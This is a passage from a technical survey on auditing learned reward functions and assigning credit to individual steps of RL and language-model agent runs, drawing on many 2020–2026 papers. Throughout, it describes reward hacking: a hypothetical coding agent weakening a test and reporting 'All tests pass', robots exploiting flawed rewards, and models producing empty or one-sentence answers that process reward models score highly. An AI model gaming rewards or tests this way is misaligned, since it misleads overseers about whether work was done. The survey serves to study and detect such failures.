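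StateMask, from 2023, interacts with the environment. It trains a second network, the mask, which decides at each step whether to let the agent act or to replace its action with a random one. If $\eta(\pi)$ is the agent's expected return and $\eta(\bar\pi)$ its expected return with the mask in control of these replacements, training minimises

$$|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\bar\pi)|.$$

The mask learns to randomise the steps that hardly affect the return. A step's importance is the probability that the mask does not randomise it. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training by assuming that random actions are never better on average than the agent's own. Its mask is trained to maximise the return plus a small bonus for every step it randomises. This took 16.8 percent less training time than StateMask on average and identified important steps about as accurately.

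The test of accuracy in *RICE* was itself an intervention. The researchers took the stretch of a run with the highest average importance, replaced the agent's actions there with random ones, and let the agent finish the run normally. The fidelity score is

$$\log(d/d_{\max})-\log(l/L),$$

where $d$ is the average change in reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the stretch and $L$ the length of the run. A tenth of the run that accounts for half of the largest possible change would score $\log 5$, or about 1.6. The researchers applied the test to 500 runs for each setting, in simulated robots and in applications such as network defence and autonomous driving.

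This is good evidence that the chosen steps mattered to the outcome, but it doesn't show whether the agent's action raised or lowered the score compared with a sensible alternative. Random actions are also a poor baseline for a coding agent. A random terminal command might delete the repository, so nearly every step could look essential.

### Credit for language-model agents

Several 2026 methods adapt these ideas to agents that act through text. Their main tests are ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

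*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, which adds the successful outcome to the prompt of the agent's own language model and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action in the run. In theory, the method should divide this hindsight probability by the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues consider that second probability intractable, so they divide by the average hindsight probability over all the steps in the run. The resulting ratio therefore compares different steps with each other. A routine command that the model would have predicted without knowing the outcome could get a high ratio even if it contributed little.

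On ALFWorld, a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 91.4 percent of the time when trained with HCAPO, up from 77.6 percent with GRPO, a standard method that gives every step in a run the same credit. On WebShop, the rate rose from 66.1 to 73.8 percent. Scoring the actions took only 8.3 percent of the training time. However, HCAPO sets negative hindsight signals to zero in successful runs to avoid discouraging useful actions. An auditor therefore could not use it to find a harmful step in a run that scored well, such as the coding run.

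*AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier method, GiGPO, which finds steps in different runs that share the same state. GiGPO credits each step with the return that followed, minus the average return for that state, and adds this to the credit for the whole run. *AdaStep* shows that the result can be misleading, using two WebShop runs that both chose the correct flavour of a snack on the same page. One finished in 8 steps, while the other took a detour and finished in 23. Because later rewards count for less, GiGPO gave the same correct click a credit of 3.33 in the short run and −1.51 in the long one.

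AdaStep multiplies the step-level credit in each state by a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w^*(s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\mathrm{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_a[\mathrm{Var}(R\mid s,a)]}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R$ is the return that actually followed. The numerator is the variance in return due to the choice of action, and the second term in the denominator is the variance that remains among runs with the same action. Suppose half of the coding runs weaken the test and have an average return of 0.90, while the others average 0.20. The variance due to the choice is 0.35², or about 0.12. If later events add the same amount of variance, the weight is 0.5.

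This weight minimises the average squared error under the method's assumptions, but it also shrinks the true effect, in this case from 0.35 above the state's average to 0.175. An auditor would therefore do better to report the original estimate with its uncertainty. In the snack example, AdaStep gave the two identical clicks credits of 1.07 and 0.35. Both are now positive, but they can't both be correct, because a given action in a given state has only one causal contribution.

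The weight can be calculated only for states with at least two different actions and at least two returns for each. For other states, AdaStep leaves the step-level credit at full strength because this worked best in training. Success on WebShop was 82.4 percent, compared with 80.1 percent when the researchers set that credit to zero. This rule is reasonable for training but bad for an audit, because it gives full weight to credit that can't be checked. Coding runs would also rarely reach exactly the same state twice.

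Wang and colleagues tested the credit itself by comparing each method's credit with estimates from separate samples of the same actions, for 3,666 groups of WebShop steps. AdaStep had the lowest squared error. These estimates came from recorded runs, not restored states, but the test is still more relevant to an audit than the success rate.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which also combines run-level and step-level credit. GACA measures how surprising each response was by its average negative log-probability per token, and divides this by the run's average to get $c_t$. It gives the step-level credit a weight of $0.5+0.25c_t$, capped at 1, and the run-level credit the rest. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the success rate was 96.88 percent, compared with 93.05 percent for the best fixed weight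 and 88.54 percent when the surprise scores were randomly shuffled within each run.

The shuffling result suggests that surprise helps identify where to apply step-level credit. In a further check, the researchers sampled 32 new responses at each of 64 decision points. At the more surprising points, two responses led to different actions 17.9 percent of the time, compared with 10.4 percent at the less surprising ones. Surprise therefore indicates that the agent might have acted differently, but not that a different action would have changed the outcome. It could also miss a bad habit, because an agent that always weakens tests would do so without surprise.

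All three methods divide up a programmed reward for completing the task, so they haven't been tested on finding flaws in a learned reward. Their success in training also doesn't show that the credit is accurate. HCAPO can optionally smooth credit over neighbouring steps, which raised its success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4 to 96.9 percent. Neighbouring steps may sometimes deserve shared credit, but smoothing can also simply make learning more stable. It also removes the distinction an auditor needs to tell whether step 4 or step 5 earned the reward.

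### Showing the alternative run

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) directly targets a learned reward. Its method shows a person two short stretches of behaviour that start from the same state, along with the average reward per step that the learned reward gives to each. In the coding run, one stretch might weaken the test and the other might leave it intact. The person can then form a hypothesis about what the reward favours.

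A computer searches for informative pairs of stretches using six criteria. The two stretches should be short and similar but have clearly different rewards, and the alternative should be something an agent trained on the reward might do. The pair should also start where the choice of action matters and add something new to the pairs already shown. Wehner and colleagues tested two search methods. One adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sequences of actions by random simulation. The other makes the agent deviate from the original run three times and then continue under its own policy.

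They tried this in Emergency, a small grid that represents a burning building. Each run lasts 75 steps. The true reward is 10 for each of seven people rescued and 1 for each step spent using a fire extinguisher. They trained an expert on this reward, then learned a new reward from 1,000 of the expert's runs.

To measure whether the pairs were informative, they trained a neural network as a stand-in for a person. It received 46 hand-made features of each stretch, such as the number of people saved, and learned from 800 pairs to predict the learned reward. On new pairs, its predictions correlated with the learned reward at 0.60 at most. It learned the most from pairs produced by the tree search and much less from randomly generated ones. The better pairs took longer to produce, at 14.9 seconds each for the tree search, 5.5 for the deviation method and 0.04 for random generation.

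These pairs can show that a decision sometimes matters greatly, but they don't estimate its average causal contribution, because the search selects for large differences in reward. The search also concentrated on early steps, where rewards fluctuated more. The pairs it found started at step 21 on average, compared with step 43 for random pairs, so an auditor who relied on the search's pairs could overlook a problem near the end of a run.

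The experiment used one learned reward in one environment and had no human participants. It measured how well the network could predict the reward, but a person might predict a reward fairly well without noticing that it is wrong.

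## When do comparisons of whole runs miss a wrong reward, and when do they catch it?

Developers usually check a learned reward by comparing whole runs rather than individual steps. The simplest test is held-out preference accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the learned reward scores the better run higher. On the benchmark of tool-using runs in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, the best model averaged 69.96 percent, where guessing would give 50. Several models did worse than chance on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens.

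A developer who has a trusted score for each run can also check how closely the learned returns follow it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) plots learned against true returns for simulated robots and reports the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a measure that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* gives it as

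$$\sigma_{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite order. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 means full disagreement. For a humanoid robot learning to stand, the method in the ranking paper reached 0.63, while four other methods scored between −0.01 and 0.35.

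The test that takes the most resources is to train a policy on the learned reward and score its runs with the true reward or human judges. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) avoids this test for that reason, and because a trained policy tests the reward only on the runs that the reward ranks highest. It argues that ranking a large and diverse set of runs measures alignment more directly. But a wrong reward can cause most of its harm in those highest-ranked runs.

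### High accuracy and bad behaviour

The 2022 experiments by Tien and colleagues used small networks and simulated robots. They are still useful because the researchers both tested each reward's accuracy and trained a policy on it. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must move its tip to a target. Of the other two robots, one must feed a patient and the other must scratch an itch on a person's arm.

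Tien and colleagues made an expert policy act at random with a probability between 0 and 1 to get runs of varying quality. In each pair of runs, the one that scored higher on a programmed true reward counted as better. Pairing 324 runs with one another gave 52,326 training pairs, and pairing 60 other runs gave 1,770 test pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and scored both policies with both rewards. Each cell below lists the policy trained on the learned reward first. The results are averages over three training runs.

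| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100; 0.827 | 45.0; 3.4 | −42.7; −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603; 0.990 | 277.2; 124.0 | −27.4; 128.9 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.013; 0.970 | 16.6; 10.3 | −47.2; 248.4 |

Saliency maps, which show how the reward responds to each input, helped explain the failures. In the Reacher data, faster joint movement was associated with slightly higher rewards, so the learned reward included a small bonus for speed. The robot folded its arm and spun it. The feeding reward wrongly relied on signed distance, as described earlier. The scratching reward did too, and it also favoured movement in two of the robot's joints. That robot swung the end of its arm in circles near the itch.

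Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It didn't help the feeding robot, because the learned reward misused the spoon's position, which the true reward also depends on.

Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test runs came from the same source as the training runs. The bad test runs were bad because of random actions, which the learned reward could detect. For example, it correctly gave a lower score to a Reacher arm that only folded than to one that reached the target. The test set had few or no examples of a robot spinning fast on purpose.

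More data of the same kind didn't reliably help. On Reacher, as the number of training pairs increased from 780 to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 percent and the success rate from 4 to 10 percent, but the true score fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

A whole-run comparison could easily have caught these flaws, as the learned scores in the table show. The Reacher reward gave 45.0 to the robot that spun its arm and 3.4 to the one that usually reached the target. An auditor who showed a person one run from each policy would have seen at once that the person's preference contradicted the scores. Like the accuracy test, this test compares two complete runs, but one of them comes from a policy that had optimised the reward.

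The comparison can also show when the reward is not to blame. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained on the learned reward did badly even with the largest dataset. But the learned reward ranked that policy correctly, giving it 191 and the better policy 816. Tien and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to a failure of policy training.

Finding a flaw this way doesn't necessarily fix it. In each of 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the newest policy, added comparisons involving them to the training data, and updated the reward and the policy. Test error was still very low afterward, and performance was still poor.

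### The choice of runs

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) shows that a correlation measured under a reference policy places no constraint on states and actions that the policy never visits.

Tien and colleagues saw the effect when they measured EPIC distances between learned rewards and the true reward. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the reward's training data (0.210 against 0.233), but farther from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

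Recent studies also find that preference tests are a weak guide to how well a reward works in training. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that methods differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed similarly across 12 control tasks. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), two reward models did about equally well on preference tests but gave different results when used for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) concludes that training a judge too far for accuracy can even make it less useful as a reward.

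Choosing better runs to compare can reduce the problem without step-level labels. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) studied small grid worlds with misleading cues. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If every successful run goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success just as well as reaching the goal does. A run that stops somewhere else separates the two explanations, because the water is still but the agent hasn't reached the goal.

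The method picks the runs whose rank would reveal most about the reward, then ranks them all. On a task with lava, the average return rose from 8.70 to 17.65 with the same number of comparisons, and the standard deviation across five random seeds fell from 12.83 to 1.97. With ordinary methods, the learned reward favoured the misleading cue in some seeds and the real goal in others. The gains were small on two of the six tasks, and five seeds is a small sample.

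For software agents, the results of Shum and colleagues suggest testing a reward model on all the runs, good and bad. They compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several coding runs, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percent. Training on one went smoothly, but training on the other collapsed. Picking the best run depends only on which run scores highest, whereas AUC and calibration take all the runs into account. The two models differed by 0.095 in AUC, the probability that a resolved run scores higher than an unresolved one, and the better model was also three times better calibrated.

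An agent trained on the researchers' final reward model scored 31.3 on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work. An agent trained on a reward model with similar selection performance but lower AUC and poor calibration scored 15.0. AUC and calibration are also whole-run tests, so the problem could be detected without attributing reward to steps.

Comparing runs also makes cheating easier to recognise. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked language models to find cheating in 517 synthetic coding runs averaging 26 turns. The best model's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 45 percent when it read one run at a time to 63 percent when it read several together. Models also identified the type of cheating more accurately when more of the runs in the group were honest.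 In the six-step coding example, the weakened test would stand out more next to runs that still required 29 February.

If people are too expensive, a second reward model can serve as the judge, as long as it doesn't share the training reward's flaw. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies that put heavy weight on harmlessness refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward favoured these refusals, while a reward model not used in training penalised them.

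### Why a flaw at one step gets lost in the total

Even with the right runs, a flaw that affects one step can be hard to see in the total reward. Suppose a learned reward wrongly adds 0.3 when an agent weakens a test, which happens at one step in a 100-step run. An auditor pairs runs that contain this step with similar runs that don't. The other differences in reward are noise, independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step in each run.

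Let $\delta$ be the size of the flaw, $\sigma$ the noise, $T$ the number of steps and $n$ the number of pairs. The size of the flaw in standard errors is

$$z_{\text{total}}=\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{\sigma\sqrt{2T}},\qquad z_{\text{step}}=\frac{\delta\sqrt n}{\sigma\sqrt 2}.$$

The 2 appears because both runs in a pair contribute noise.

| Pairs of runs | Flaw in the totals | Flaw at the step |
|---|---|---|
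| 1 | 0.21 standard errors | 2.1 standard errors |
| 20 | 0.95 standard errors | 9.5 standard errors |

The signal at the step is $\sqrt{100}=10$ times as strong, because the total includes noise from 99 irrelevant steps. (Comparing short fragments would reduce this dilution by making $T$ smaller.)

An auditor who doesn't know where the flaw is must search all 100 steps, and some will look unusual by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5 percent, a step must stand out by about 3.5 standard errors, compared with about 2 for a single test of the totals. One pair is therefore too few for this search. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the flaw, the auditor needs 5 pairs with step rewards, or 175 with totals alone.

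Such a flaw is even harder to detect from held-out accuracy. If the noise reflects real differences in quality, the extra 0.3 reverses the ranking only when the honest run was ahead by less than 0.3, which happens in about 8 percent of pairs that compare an honest run with one that weakened a test. If one held-out pair in ten is of this kind, accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

These figures depend on three assumptions. One is that the auditor can line up the steps, but agents rarely do the same thing at the same step number. If the flaw fell on a given step number in only 30 percent of the twenty pairs, the signal there would drop from 9.5 to about 2 standard errors. The auditor could instead line up steps by content, for example by grouping every edit to a test, but would then have to find those steps reliably. *HINTBench* (2026) reports that models flag risky agent runs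 reasonably well but are much worse at locating the step responsible.

The noise also has to be independent across steps. If the noise in any two steps of a run has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the reward model gives higher scores to the agent's writing style, the signal in the totals falls from 0.95 to 0.29 standard errors, while the step-level signal stays at 9.5. But potential shaping can add large swings to individual steps that sum to zero over the run. If all the noise were of this kind, a single pair of totals would show the flaw exactly, and the step rewards would be less reliable than the totals.

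The third assumption is that the credit stays at the step that earned it. A method that infers step rewards from totals might spread the 0.3 evenly over ten steps. With twenty pairs, the signal at each step would then be 0.95 standard errors, no better than for the totals. The method might instead assign all the credit to the passing test result, and the auditor would find a strong signal at a step that the reviewer accepts.

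Totals reveal a flaw more clearly than single steps do when it affects every step. If the reward wrongly adds 0.02 per step, then with twenty pairs, the error is 6.3 standard errors in the totals but only 0.63 at any one step. Reacher's bonus for speed was probably like this, since the robot could collect it continuously by spinning. Optimisation can make a slight flaw obvious in the total by leading the agent to exploit it repeatedly within a run. But a coding agent may need to weaken only one test, so training could make that behaviour more common without increasing its effect on each run.

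Dilution also depends on comparing runs that differ at many steps. If two transcripts differ at only one step and the reward is a sum of separate step rewards, the other 99 steps add nothing to the difference, so the totals show the flaw as clearly as the step does. *Aligning Agents via Planning* includes some pairs close to this, made with small edits to the agent's text that kept the recorded tool calls and outputs. Even so, its evaluators often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a run after a series of helpful turns.

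### Audits of whole responses

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used matched edits to test whether reward models respond to details that shouldn't matter. Each prompt came with a preferred and a rejected response, and a model's confidence was the Bradley–Terry probability it gave to the preferred one. The researchers made ten kinds of edit, some to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and others to the responses, such as synonyms, extra length or translation into another language.

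If $\Delta M$ is the drop in confidence for each pair of responses, the effect size is

$$\hat e=\frac{\text{mean}(\Delta M)}{\text{standard deviation}(\Delta M)}.$$

To test whether a drop could be due to chance, the researchers randomly flip the signs of the individual differences many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the observed one. They also limit the share of false alarms across the ten tests, for the same reason that a search over 100 steps needs a higher threshold.

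On chat prompts, 21 of 26 reward models did not stay reliable across both kinds of change. Translating the responses significantly reduced confidence in 22 of them, with effect sizes of up to 0.74. The models were more robust on mathematics and code.

Zang and colleagues then checked whether the audit predicted the results of training. With each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, they trained one language model normally and another under the same kinds of disturbance as in the audit. GPT-5 judged which gave better answers. The rank correlation between a reward model's risk and the success of the language model trained under disturbance was −0.881. This is more informative than an accuracy score, but choosing reward models from the two extremes can strengthen a correlation. The result also doesn't show that the audit predicts kinds of failure it didn't test.

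The method applies to single responses, and only part of it carries over to agent runs. An auditor could reword the summary at step 6 of the coding run and check that the score stays the same. But if the auditor changed "All tests pass" to report a failure, the score *should* change. A reward model that ignores the weakened test at step 4 would also do well in this kind of audit, because its fault is not responding to something important.

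Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, searched for the high-scoring bad responses that ordinary test sets lack. They trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learned to use the reward model's internal activations to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good responses. The Hacker lost reward whenever the Auditor classified a response as a likely exploit, so both had to improve. The tests covered sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), excessive length and cheating on coding tasks.

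For one comparison, the researchers selected 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The average reward was 0.91 for the good responses and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor gave the good responses an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34. The rewards were bound to be close because the researchers chose only responses that scored above 0.85, so the Auditor's ability to tell the two groups apart is the more important finding.

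In one sample of high-scoring responses from the coding task, 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine. A reviewer who read only a few of them would probably have realised that something was wrong with the reward, without attributing any score to individual steps.

Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious responses during training. With one 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of cheating on code fell from 56.9 percent under standard training to 18.4 percent. The share of problems it solved on held-out tests rose slightly, from 37.1 to 38.4 percent. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses reduced cheating less, to 32.3 percent.

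The Auditor would be difficult to apply to long agent runs. It needs access to the reward model's internals, and it transfers poorly between coding and the other two problems, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. Beigi and colleagues also warn that it may miss failures caused by the preference data. If annotators had favoured confident summaries, for example, the Auditor could learn to treat such summaries as a sign of quality. It also gives one probability for a whole response, so it might flag the coding run without showing whether the weakened test or the summary was responsible.

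## What have step-level inspections of learned rewards found?

Researchers have examined single steps and identified the exact cue that a learned reward depends on, which they can't identify from a score for a whole run. They have been less successful at predicting whether a wrong cue will lead to bad behaviour.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) believed their paper, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, was the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions. They wanted to inspect the reward directly because a bad policy can result from either a wrong reward or a failure to optimise it in training. They fitted each reward model to the true reward on steps from an expert's runs. This should be easier than learning from noisy human preferences, but the models still learned some surprising rules.

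The researchers looked for important inputs using saliency maps and occlusion maps, which are made by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how the reward changes. They tested the resulting hypotheses by giving the model hand-made steps that might never occur in practice. They also tried several other attribution methods, including Shapley values, but these performed poorly on their tasks.

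### A reward for hiding the goal

The first task was a gridworld shown as an 11-by-11 greyscale image, with a goal block in either the top left or the bottom right corner. The agent received a reward of 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. A model needs two images to calculate this reward correctly, the one before the step, which shows where the goal is, and the one after it, which shows whether the agent has covered the goal.

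The saliency maps showed that the learned reward responded mainly to the second image. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the model gave 0 if it could see a goal block and 1 if it couldn't. This shortcut works in training because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. Three hand-made steps supported the guess:

| Hand-made step | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| The image contains no goal | 0 | Close to 1 |
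| The agent reaches one of two goals | 1 | Close to 0 |
| The agent reaches one of many goals | 1 | Negative |

The researchers then trained policies in a gridworld with goals in both corners. The learned reward was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative otherwise, instead of 1 and 0. Yet policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, probably because covering one of the two goals still leaves fewer visible, so the reward rises when the agent reaches one.

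The shortcut could make an agent fail completely in a different environment. Michaud and colleagues describe a gridworld containing an object that removes every goal block when the agent reaches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn a true return of 0. They didn't run this experiment, but the hand-made step with no goal suggests this result. Comparing ordinary runs from either of the two original gridworlds would probably not have revealed the danger, because the agent couldn't remove a goal in them.

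### A reward for reading the score

The other tasks were Atari games, where the reward model saw the four latest frames. In Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the reward depended most consistently on the position of the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended on the score display.

The difference comes from when each game updates its display. Seaquest changes the digits in the same frame as the reward, so a model only has to detect that change. Breakout changes them one step later, which is too late for the model to use.

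Michaud and colleagues removed the display without retraining the reward models and plotted the predicted reward at each step. The Breakout predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. The researchers also trained policies on the true and learned rewards, with and without the display, and measured their true returns:

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
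|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Unlike in the gridworld, the learned rewards were clearly worse than the true ones, but the step-level evidence poorly predicted where they would do worst. The Breakout reward followed the ball and kept working without the display, yet its policies earned only 35 to 39 percent of what the true reward achieved. The Seaquest reward's policies earned 58 percent, even after the reward lost its main cue. The comparison is rough because the games differ in many other ways.

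Michaud and colleagues explain that their methods treat all changes in the reward as equally important. Multiplying every reward by a large positive number changes all the outputs but leaves the best policy the same. Potential shaping also preserves the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may change the numbers only slightly, but it changes what the agent tries to do. The researchers call their methods conservative because these highlight major differences along with many irrelevant ones. They also warn that the methods can miss real problems.

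Tien and colleagues had an easier task with their later saliency maps, because their robots' behaviour had already shown that something was wrong.

### Locating a planted error

Researchers can also test whether a reward that scores every step detects a known mistake. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) reports such a test on written solutions to problems. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, here an expert's worked solutions.

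The method trains a classifier to estimate the probability $D$ that a token belongs to good reasoning, given the text before it. The token's reward is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, which is positive when $D$ is above one half. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's own solutions that reach the same answer. The bad examples are solutions with a different answer and expert solutions with deliberately added errors. A *dense* reward is trained on labels for every token, and an *interval* reward is trained on labels for every fifteenth token.

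The test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions written by a language model and changed one operator or number in each, leaving the final answer alone. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, they estimated the position of the error as

$$\hat t=\arg\max_t\,\max(0,\;r_{t-1}-r_t),$$

which is the point where the reward falls most sharply from one token to the next. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 1 or 7 tokens of the change. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the accuracy expected by chance, which follows from the gains over chance that they report.

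| Reward model built on | Dense, within 1 token | Dense, within 7 tokens | Interval, within 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6%; 11.4% | 54.9%; 31.3% | 65.5%; 52.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8%; 12.1% | 80.6%; 33.1% | 86.1%; 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0%; 11.7% | 70.3%; 31.8% | 78.9%; 52.9% |

The highest accuracy is 86.1 percent, which is less impressive given that chance alone would give 56.0 percent. The dense results within one token are four to five times the chance level, which is good evidence that the reward responds to the errors themselves.

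The test favoured the method in two ways. The classifier had trained on similar errors, including flipped operators and altered numbers. Every test solution also contained an error, so the accuracy doesn't show how often the reward drops sharply in a correct solution.

Finding a wrong step is also a different task from finding a wrong reward. In the six-step coding run, if the reward model hardly responded to the weakened test, the reward would not drop at step 4. An auditor could recognise the missing drop as a sign of a flaw only if they already knew that step 4 was wrong.

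A reward can pass this test and still train a bad policy. The dense reward located errors far better than chance, but Qwen2.5-7B solved 38.4 percent of the GSM8K problems after training with it, compared with 70.1 percent after imitating the expert and 85.8 percent after training with a reward learned only from a label on the last token. The dense reward also helped rank whole solutions, raising accuracy to 55.7 percent when it chose the best of 16 attempts by the badly trained policy. The researchers attribute the poor training to noisy token-level rewards, which made the process unstable. However, Qwen3-4B reached 89.6 percent with a dense reward.

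One of their checks used only scores for whole solutions, yet it still showed that the reward correlated more with a solution's format than with its correctness. In an early version of the method, which used a smaller model and lacked the rule about matching answers, the correlations were 0.28 with format and 0.18 with correctness. After the researchers added that rule and the deliberate errors, they were 0.11 with format and 0.54 with correctness.

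### How adding up step scores invites exploitation

Even when a model scores individual steps sensibly, the rule for combining those scores can cause problems. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Stop Summation*, using a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged each step of mathematical solutions.

Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score still to come. If $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, $n$ the number of steps and $w$ the step with the lowest score, the two rules are

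$$G_t^{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=t}^{n}\gamma^{i-t}r_i,\qquad
G_t^{\text{min}}=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Under the min rule, the worst step sets the value of the whole solution. The steps before it share the blame because they led to it, and the steps after it get no credit. In practice, Cheng and colleagues use a smoother version. They multiply each score by a weight, then add up the results as usual:

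$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

The lowest scores get the largest weights, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the sum approaches the exact minimum.

The example is a solution with three planning steps followed by six solving steps, some of them wrong. The credits below use $\gamma=1$ and $T=1$ and leave out the baseline that training normally subtracts. I calculated the step scores from the published credits.

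| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the smoothed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2. Planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3. Planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4. Solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5. Solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6. Solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7. Solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8. Solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9. Solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

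With the sum, training makes the planning steps more likely and every solving step less likely. A solution that stopped after planning would score 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the full attempt, so the model learns to plan without solving anything. The smoothed minimum makes every step of the failed solution less likely, with the largest drop at step 5, the first wrong step.

The same difference appears in the coding run if its steps score 0.3, 0.3, −0.3, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The sum is 0.90, and the agent could raise it to 1.80 by running the tests three more times. Repeating the tests would leave the minimum at −0.3. But the minimum depends on how the reward model divides the total among the steps. An even split of the same 0.90 has a minimum of 0.15. Potential shaping preserves the total but not the minimum, so the min rule makes sense only if each step's score is meaningful by itself.

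In training on about 8,000 mathematics problems, performance with the sum rule collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks was about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5. With the min rule, training stayed stable for over 200 steps and the average reached 49.3, compared with 48.3 for a reward that only checked final answers. Combining the min rule with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave the best result, 53.3.

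The min rule delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on the process reward alone. They describe three forms of exploitation:

- **Planning without solving:** the sum rule encouraged this, as in the example.
- **One enormous step:** this came from a baseline that penalised solutions with more steps.
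- **No real steps:** the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so it scored such text without knowing that no solution would follow.

In another experiment, the final-answer checker also made errors. It accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five steps of their first appearance.

### Exploiting the lowest score

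In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a different process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They used it to train a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, again taking the lowest step score as the reward for each solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0 percent. The language model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step.

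The flaw in that answer is an omission, which is obvious from reading the whole answer. An auditor who looked only for incorrect steps with high scores would miss it, because no step is wrong.

A second model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance of success after each step, and Tiwari and colleagues used its last estimate as the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. The problems may have been too hard for such a small language model, but that wouldn't explain the high reward.

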